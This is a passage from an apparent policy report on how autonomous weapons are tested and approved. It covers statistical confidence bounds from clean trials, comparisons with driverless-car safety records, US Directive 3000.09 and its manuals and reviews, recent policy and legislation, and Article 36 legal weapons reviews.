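Let *p* be the probability that a weapon fails in one trial, for instance by attacking the wrong vehicle. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers don't know *p*, but they can rule out values that would have made a clean record unlikely, usually meaning less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

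*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ *n* approximates it well, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 60 clean firings, the 95% upper confidence bound on the weapon's failure rate is 4.9%. The weapon may be far better than that, but the trials can't show it, because a weapon that fails one firing in 20 still has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 60. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the weapon fails once, the bound after 60 firings rises to 7.7%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials with no other failures.

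Three thousand trials may be practical for a cheap drone that testers can fly again, but hardly for an expensive missile that they can fire only once. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is also too high for a weapon that encounters friendly aircraft as often as the Patriot did in Iraq. To show that a weapon makes fewer than one error in a million encounters, testers would need about three million clean encounters.

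### Conditions that no trial sampled

The bound covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose that a share *q* of the weapon's real use will happen in other conditions, such as smoke or a crowded street. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a cautious way to handle an assumption that might not hold, which is to count the system as failing whenever it doesn't. If the weapon fails every time it meets an unsampled condition, the bound on its overall failure rate becomes

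(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q*

With 60 clean firings and a *q* of 2%, the bound rises from 4.9% to about 6.8%. More firings in the same conditions reduce *p* but do not change *q*, so the bound cannot fall below 2%.

| Clean trials | Bound if nothing is unsampled | Bound if *q* is 2% | Bound if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
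| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 10.01% |

Whether testers should repeat trials or add new conditions depends on how many trials they have already run. After 60 clean firings with a *q* of 2%, another 60 clean firings would reduce the bound to 4.4%, while halving *q* would reduce it to 5.8%. After 3,000 clean firings with the same *q*, doubling the number of firings would barely change the bound, while halving *q* would reduce it to 1.1%.

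The trials contain no evidence of how often the weapon fails in unsampled conditions, so the calculation assumes that it always does, extreme as that may seem. If engineers could show that it fails in at most 10% of those conditions, a *q* of 2% would add only 0.2 percentage points instead of 2. They would have to get that evidence elsewhere, perhaps from simulations designed to find rare failures.

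Estimating *q* is also difficult, because it requires forecasting where and how troops will use the weapon, which depends partly on what the enemy does. If a weapon is meant for towns but tested only on a cleared range, *q* is close to 100% and the formula gives no useful bound.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the weapon doesn't change, and that the trials are a representative sample of the conditions they cover.

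Weapons trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 60 firings took place over six days, ten a day, and each day's weather and scenery determined whether all ten succeeded or all ten failed. The testers would effectively have six trials, and the bound would be 39%.

Even a slight doubt that trial results are independent can matter if the record is long. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident a cautious assessor could be that a driverless car's software misclassifies fewer than 1% of situations. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, clean results at first raised confidence but beyond some point lowered it, eventually to zero. An extremely long clean record starts to look like the product of steady, easy conditions, which even bad software could handle.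 The calculation takes the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs, so a real assessor need not lose this much confidence.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a record with some failures can allow confidence to approach 100%. This may be because a record without failures does not show whether failures come in clusters.

A representative sample contains each condition about as often as it occurs in real use. Testers who want to find faults should look for the most confusing vehicles, but doing so makes their sample unrepresentative. If the weapon passes a deliberately hard set of trials, its failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the bound. But if it fails some of them, testers can't estimate the overall rate without knowing how common those hard cases are in war.

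### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

In the early 1990s, engineers were putting software in control of aircraft and trains, with safety targets that looked impossible to check. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

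Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the faults programmers had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

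The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Target recognition probably has the same problem, because two neural networks trained on the same photographs are likely to be wrong about the same unfamiliar truck.

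Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. A thousand clean hours therefore support a prediction about roughly the next thousand. In a command and control system they described, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew about 3.7-fold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones can be very rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

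These targets are much stricter than any a military is likely to set for a drone. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection against the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against faults. Butler and Finelli call anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours "low reliability", and testers can measure rates in that range. The 1993 papers therefore give good reason not to expect tests to confirm the very low error rates that a large fleet would need if it met civilians millions of times, but they give little reason to avoid testing weapons.

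Civil aviation went ahead without such confirmation. Its software guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could verify one. They relied on good engineering practice instead. Weapons developers could argue for the same treatment. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

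### The comparison with driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

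Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven about that far: it reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. They also imply about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with just over 1,000 for human drivers.

This record doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, since Waymo drove those miles in service, not in tests before release. Waymo could also learn something useful before reaching hundreds of millions of miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates. Weapons testers can do something similar by counting how often the software mislabels something, whether or not the weapon would have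 fired. They would still have to show that the frequent small errors have the same causes as the rare terrible ones.

Even Waymo's record covers only certain conditions. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and its data include little or no snow. Its very good record on city streets was therefore weak evidence about how its cars would handle freeway work zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban came after Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

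Autonomous weapons can't build up a record of real use as Waymo did. Its driverless taxis carry passengers every day, among people who mostly want to avoid a crash, and the company has to report crashes to a federal regulator. Autonomous weapons do their real job only in a war, many destroy themselves when they work, and the people who sent one may never learn what it hit. Even if the GARC speedboats had run without failure for all of their 450 or so hours on patrol against Iran, that would only show that they fail less than about once in 150 hours. Waymo also improved its cars on roads that didn't change in response, whereas an enemy will look for conditions in which the weapon does badly.

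### What prior evidence can add

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini still agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but stressed that it applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as a verified simple backup system, simulations or experience building similar products. Bayesian methods use this evidence to set a prior probability, then update it with the result of each trial.

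A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could honestly defend one. Zhao and colleagues ask for less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and the method then assumes the worst about everything else. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than a more modest limit *p* is at least

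*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

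The same formula works for a weapon that must fail less than once in 1,000 trials. If engineers are 90% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000, about 750 clean trials are enough. If they are 10% confident, they need about 5,200, which is more than the standard calculation requires.

The reduction in trials is justified only if the 90% prior is. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous *n* products all met their safety targets. For an observer with no other information, the probability that the next product will too is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This calculation assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and few developers have ten earlier autonomous weapons with known failure rates.

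Clean trials can't improve a prior about conditions that the tests left out, such as the presence of ambulances. The method of Zhao and colleagues also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. For example, if engineers have reason to believe only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, running more trials can't support a claim of 1 in a million.

Poor records can also make a cautious analysis too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew only that a classifier had failed with those who also knew whether it had raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. After one failure, the less informed assessors could conclude that a moderate number of further successes would restore their confidence. In some cases, the better informed assessors would need about 1,000 times as many, or no number would be enough. A weapon's test log should therefore distinguish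 an attack on a bus from a failure to attack a tank.

### What a software update does to earlier results

A fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some large, old systems another fix is about as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Strictly, then, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after every update. If developers update a weapon weekly, testers would have to run about 430 trials a day to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each version.

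Discarding all the earlier results would be wasteful if the update is small. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original version did. The requirement is higher because the assessor started with a strong belief that the original version met the engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

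For the weapon that passed after about 750 trials, the same calculation gives about 200 further trials if developers are 99% confident that an update is harmless, and 1,900 if they are 80% confident. Developers can therefore avoid many trials if they can show that the update is harmless, for example by replaying recorded sensor data through both versions and examining every case where the decisions differ. Confidence of 99% might be reasonable for a correction to a map display. It is harder to justify for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change the network's output for images unrelated to the fault being fixed.

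Waymo's software also changed over the course of its 271.3 million miles. The company evaluates each release before deployment to decide whether it is safe enough, rather than relying on the mileage total, and later uses the crash record to check whether its evaluations work. A military could do the same only if it had a comparable record to check its own evaluations against.

Developers can also keep the parts that limit harm separate from the parts they update often, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for safety-critical functions in general. If a geofence runs on its own computer with its own position sensor, 3,000 clean trials of the geofence remain valid when the target recognition software changes. They don't show whether the new software will attack the right vehicle inside the fence.

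## What US policy requires before an autonomous weapon is fielded

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as anticipated. Senior officials decide what is sufficient, and US policy sets no minimum number of trials without a failure. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Another rewrite was due by September 2026.

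### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers how the department designs, buys, tests, fields and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. An unarmed drone that finds targets for someone else's missile therefore falls outside it, and so does targeting software that isn't part of a weapon system. CSIS proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon.

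Every weapon that the directive covers has to go through testing, but several kinds don't need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (some kinds of jamming, for example) against equipment

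The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to weapons intended to hit equipment, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, because an operator can stop it and it mainly protects a site from missiles. But Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003 because they misidentified the airmen's aircraft as missiles. The exemptions depend on a weapon's intended targets, so they do little to reduce the risk that it will mistake something else for a target.

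A drone can change categories when its operators' rules change, so officials must document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way that isn't exempt.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a retrained neural network might need many more trials and still not trigger a review.

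### Two reviews and a waiver

The first review comes before formal development, which for most programs begins after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The table compares the main things they must verify at each review.

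| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and displays allow it |
| Limits of time and area | The design keeps engagements within them, or else the weapon stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
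| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance under those conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate item | Tests show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Monitoring after fielding | No separate item | A system is in place to notice changes in environment, data or use |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

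Only the first review includes the requirements most relevant to pursuit and misidentification, which cover limits and risks to non-targets. At that point engineers have a design and perhaps some prototypes, but no finished weapon. The directive's general policy still requires sufficient confidence about time and area limits, so officials can't ignore the subject later. But nobody has to confirm separately, just before fielding, that the finished weapon breaks off an attack when it should.

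The testing item in the second review sets no minimum standard for the weapon to meet. Officials must verify that tests "assess" the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. They can refuse a weapon that did badly in those tests, but the list doesn't require them to.

None of the three officials who approve fielding is in charge of testing. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing, takes part only in the first review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has no vote in either review, but evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have been tested rigorously and realistically, and has a representative in the working group that supports the reviewers. A negative evaluation might strongly influence the approving officials, but they can overrule it.

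Outsiders can't easily find out what evidence has satisfied the reviewers. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reports that Pentagon officials say little about which systems have gone through review. The defense bill Congress released that December called for annual updates to lawmakers on approvals and deployments.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so developers must still test the weapon rigorously, but they don't have to convince three senior officials that they did.

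### Whether a restricted test can meet the standard

Scharre notes that the 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more accurate, because no practical number of trials can ensure that a weapon never makes a rare error, but it also gives officials more discretion. For example, if a weapon fires 60 times without failing, officials can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 20 firings, at least in the conditions tested. They could judge that sufficient for some weapons but far too little for others.

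Under the Department of Defense directive, the standard should depend on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a large warhead near a city should need more evidence than a small one at sea. The section on testing still uses the word "ensure", so one could argue that the change was smaller than it looks.

The directive requires weapons to work as expected under realistic conditions, including against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. A cleared range with a scripted target doesn't provide those conditions. A range with varied stand-ins and a red team that can jam and bait the weapon comes much closer. The directive also counts software verification, training, doctrine and tactics as sources of confidence, so a restricted live test can be part of an adequate case, provided that another part includes an opponent who adapts.

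The clause on time and area is easier to test. Testers can give the weapon a small mission area and a short time limit, cut its radio link, and see whether it breaks off the engagement. But the directive also requires engagements to be consistent with "commander and operator intentions", and the software can check only coordinates and time. A range test can't show whether a commander who approved a strike on a tank formation would still want it after the tanks have scattered. Exercises might help if commanders wrote down their intentions in detail beforehand and compared them with the recorded engagements.

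Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Human monitors make this harder, because they tend to stop a run when the software does something new, as DARPA's test pilots did. The department's 2024 manual on operational testing defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise from interactions between simple components within a complex AI system. That definition arguably doesn't cover an exchange of fire between two countries' weapons, because the enemy's weapons aren't components of the system. On that reading, a program could analyze emergent behavior thoroughly without studying escalation.

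### What counts as failure and fielding

Under the directive, a weapon has failed if it can't perform "as intended or designed", and the causes can include human error, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A developer therefore can't exclude a wrongful attack from the failure count by blaming the enemy or a confused operator. Both Patriot shootdowns were failures under this definition, however one divides the blame between the software and the crews. It is less clear whether the definition covers escalation, because a weapon that returns fire exactly as its programmers intended may help start a larger battle without having failed.

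The directive also requires developers to minimize failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That is reasonable, since the only way to eliminate wrongful attacks is never to attack. But the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so the same test results could support approval or rejection.

The definition of fielding determines when the second review must happen. It includes prototypes in operational use, so a program can't avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype. But it excludes exercises, so troops can try out a weapon in a large exercise before the second review. This helps testing because such an exercise can have more vehicles, more confusion and busier operators than an ordinary trial. It also means range safety staff have to protect more people from a weapon that nobody has yet approved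 for fielding.

Trials in a war zone are harder to classify. If a unit sends ten experimental drones against enemy vehicles, mainly to collect data, the drones are being tested but are also in operational use. The directive doesn't explicitly discuss this case. The more natural reading is that the drones need approval first, because otherwise any new weapon could be used in war as an experiment.

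### The testing manual and the guidebook

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense's operational test office issued in December 2024, contains more detailed procedures for weapons and other systems that use AI. One of its most useful requirements is an independent test dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the data they used for training and their own checks. The dataset must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, and testers should expand it over time.

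Independent data should help with the problem in Shaya's experiment, where the network usually misidentified vehicles from unfamiliar angles. But the independent dataset draws on existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning, and may be entirely synthetic, so it will include an unusual water truck only if somebody thought to add one.

A dataset also can't test pursuit or escalation very well, because recorded images don't react to what the weapon does. For "infrequent and dangerous conditions", the manual requires test strategies to include modeling and simulation and a plan to check that the models are valid, so official policy doesn't rely on live tests to cover everything.

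The manual is much less specific about the conditions that range safety measures exclude from tests. Test plans have to take account of "test range plans and safety", but the manual itself doesn't require a list of the excluded conditions like the one White and Tilney recommend for spacecraft. Testers do have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and develop a rationale for its performance "across the full space". It is hard to see how they could do that honestly without such a list.

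The manual's biggest gap is that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generative AI or other advanced types of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, because test procedures are most mature in that area. The department said it would update the manual when procedures for the other types matured.

This gap affects pursuit in particular. The simulated robot and lunar lander described earlier learned by reinforcement learning, and the way their training runs ended changed their behavior. If a drone learned to chase targets in the same way, testers would have good reason to worry that it behaves differently near the edge of a range. The directive would require them to test the drone rigorously, but the manual would give them no procedure for finding out whether it does.

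According to LawAI, Congress used the 2026 defense act to require a standardized framework for assessing AI models that the department already uses. The framework could help with generative AI, but assessing a model by itself is quite different from testing a weapon that contains it.

The department's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing fills some of the other gaps with recommendations on recording decisions and injecting faults. But these are optional, and a program short of time or money can skip them. By contrast, programs under the operational test office's oversight need the director's approval to deviate from the manual.

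### A smaller test office and an overdue rewrite

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. His memo justified the cut by citing a review that found redundant and nonessential functions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

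These cuts reduce the number of people who can check whether trials were realistic by reading the test plans, questioning the simulations and noticing when a target never tried to escape. They don't directly reduce the number of trials, because the services have their own test organizations. A smaller office could concentrate on the most dangerous weapons, but then more of the others would go without independent scrutiny.

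NSPM-11, the White House order of June 5, 2026, gave the department until September 3 to update the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the public test clauses are still those of 2023. The order also called for a classified annex by the same date, and any guidance in it would not be public.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design, and it doesn't tell the department to relax its testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and proposed an AI test range. Its definitions are fairly demanding. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness includes performing outside the intended operating conditions.

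But the order's list of qualities that testing should assure includes reliability and leaves out robustness. The omission may be accidental, but if the new directive followed the list literally, a weapon could pass just by working well in the conditions on the range. The order also promotes quick access to the most advanced commercial models. Many of these are generative AI, which the 2024 manual excludes.

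In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks of changing the directive. He asked how a revision would prevent friendly fire, and what would offset the risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. He also asked whether the Pentagon group then responsible for autonomous warfare had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm during development and testing.

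### The defense bill and the new command

Congress could limit how far the department can change the rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require the operational test office to ensure that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. This would add to the office's duties in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut most of its funding.

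The draft would also make test results more useful. It would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selections, and the department to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Recording near misses helps because they happen more often than wrongful attacks and can reveal the same fault. Weapons would also have to allow human supervision and intervention, which would be difficult for a drone like the V2U, which reportedly works without a radio link.

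Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision that would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, even if it isn't part of a weapon. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee would set up a central repository of test facilities across the country and authorize regional test hubs. More test sites would help most if they offered different terrain.

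Congress has not settled any of this. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had been through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). No final text appears to be public as of early December.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027, for initial operations. Officials plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president their choice of commander by January 7. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress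 doesn't act.

The new command would have "service-like authorities", but the directive assigns weapons testing to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command. Other combatant commands have duties concerning how they use weapons. If the new command starts to develop or buy its own, the rewritten directive will need to make it responsible for testing them, preferably through an organization separate from the people trying to field them quickly. Testing would be required in any case, but it is more likely to be neglected if no specific organization is responsible for it.

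### The case for faster fielding

People who want faster fielding argue that delay can also do harm. NSPM-11 says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors went ahead with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

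Troops who don't get an autonomous weapon will use something else, perhaps artillery or a drone with an exhausted operator, and that may kill more civilians. A fair test would compare the new weapon with the one it would replace. But that comparison depends on how often each hits the wrong target in a crowded area, which is one of the things a cleared range can't measure. A particular autonomous weapon could still be safer for civilians, but that claim needs evidence that someone has yet to collect.

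Another argument is that cheap drones go out of date quickly. The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange" with inexpensive weapons. If developers update a drone's software every week and approval takes six months, troops get either an old version or one with about 26 unreviewed updates. A long approval process can therefore produce less relevant evidence than a short one. Automating tests and repeating them after each update would be a better response than skipping them.

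Some of the delay also comes from paperwork that has little to do with testing. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to reform the approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as historically lengthy. Troops under drone attack need these weapons, and getting signatures faster doesn't weaken the test evidence.

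In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon also defended its approach by pointing to human responsibility, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive doesn't require an operator in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets officials approve weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Commanders can be responsible for such a weapon without being able to stop a particular attack, so their responsibility doesn't reduce the need to know how the weapon behaves on its own.

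The 2023 directive requires realistic conditions but no fixed number of trials, so officials could save time by cutting some repeated runs in the same conditions. Skipping the runs with unfamiliar vehicles or an uncooperative opponent would lose much more information.

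## What legal weapons reviews require

A new American weapon needs approval from senior officials and a finding from military lawyers that troops could use it lawfully. For an autonomous weapon, that finding depends heavily on test results, so a gap in the tests also leaves a gap in the legal review.

### Article 36 and the American policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol and are bound by this rule. States generally take it to cover the weapon's expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The duty rests with the state, not the company that builds the weapon, according to *The lawyer belongs at the design table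 not the final gate*, an article by the British barristers' group Pump Court Chambers. A state that buys a finished drone from abroad must still review it.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules*. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that existing American commitments imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. It also cites Pentagon Directive 2311.01, which requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The American duty may be as broad in practice as the treaty's, but the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, while a party to the protocol can't relax Article 36 by itself.

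### The rules a reviewer applies

Some of the rules concern a weapon's physical effects, such as the ban on using weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. Warhead tests and medical evidence can usually settle whether a weapon falls under this ban, and a cleared range is adequate for the warhead tests.

Other rules concern the choice of target. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave most of these to the soldier who will aim it, but when software chooses the target, the lawyer needs to know how well it chooses.

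The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the weapon mistakes a protected person or object for a target in the kind of place where troops will use it.

A related rule prohibits indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an attacker can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The law sets no maximum error rate, and the harm from a given error rate depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose a weapon hits 90% of the tanks in its area and mistakenly hits one in every 2,000 civilian vehicles. In an area with ten tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, it would hit an average of nine tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles. In a city with one tank and 4,000 civilian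 vehicles, it would hit an average of 0.9 tanks and two civilian vehicles. A lawyer might accept the weapon for use in the first area and reject it for use in the city.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander normally makes this judgment before launch, so they need to know how far from the target the weapon tends to land and how much the scene could change before it arrives.

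The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a tank stops beside a clinic, an operator with a radio link might call off the attack. Without a link, either the software has to detect the problem or commanders have to choose missions in which it is unlikely to arise. Tests can show whether the software breaks off the attack, but only if the range includes something like a clinic.

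None of these rules deals directly with escalation, so a legal review can approve a weapon that policy officials have good reason to reject.

### The evidence a lawyer needs

The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews tells reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates. It also tells them to consider the area the weapon covers and whether its users can limit its effects to the target. An autonomous weapon's failure rate means little unless testers describe the conditions in which they measured it.

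A lawyer who sees the test results only at the end can't do much about conditions the tests left out. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when states specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews and assurance. A 2026 report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines this phase. A contract is a good place to require decision logs or trials with civilian vehicles, because the developer can still plan and price them.

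The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft that government experts used as a basis for negotiation in the UN talks, goes further than the Red Cross guide in one respect. It would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under such a rule, a lack of evidence about how a weapon behaves in a town could itself be a reason not to use it there. Critics wouldn't have to prove that the weapon fails, because the people who want to use it would have to supply the evidence.

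### Reviewing a weapon tested on a cleared range

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer has to decide whether troops may use a loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks on its own. Testers have fired it 60 times on a cleared desert range, and it hit a tank every time.

The lawyer can conclude that the munition can hit a specific military objective, so it isn't indiscriminate in every setting. The absence of failures in the tests also puts the failure rate below about one in 20 at the usual 95% confidence, but only in open desert. The warhead tests may show that the munition doesn't cause unnecessary suffering.

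The trials give the lawyer no basis for concluding that the munition can distinguish a tank from a bus, or an active tank from one whose crew is climbing out to surrender. Approving the weapon for use in towns would treat the lack of evidence as proof that it can. A total ban would also go too far, because under Article 36 the lawyer must determine whether the weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", and these questions may hardly arise in some places.

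The lawyer could therefore approve the munition only for areas without civilians, but this condition is hard to meet because civilians can drive into the area during the search. A car traveling at 60 km/h covers 20 km in 20 minutes. If the munition may search for 20 minutes, commanders would have to know at launch that there are no civilians in the search area or within 20 km of it by road, or have someone watch the roads. Cutting the search to five minutes reduces that distance to 5 km. A time limit is therefore a useful condition even for a weapon that never pursues a target too far.

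The UN draft lists other limits a reviewer could adopt, including the types of target, the number of engagements and a defined perimeter. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Each condition needs its own evidence. Testers can check on a cleared range whether the munition stays within a five-minute limit. If an operator must confirm every target, testers have to check whether operators can do so properly with a realistic number of munitions in the air.

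### When a weapon needs another review

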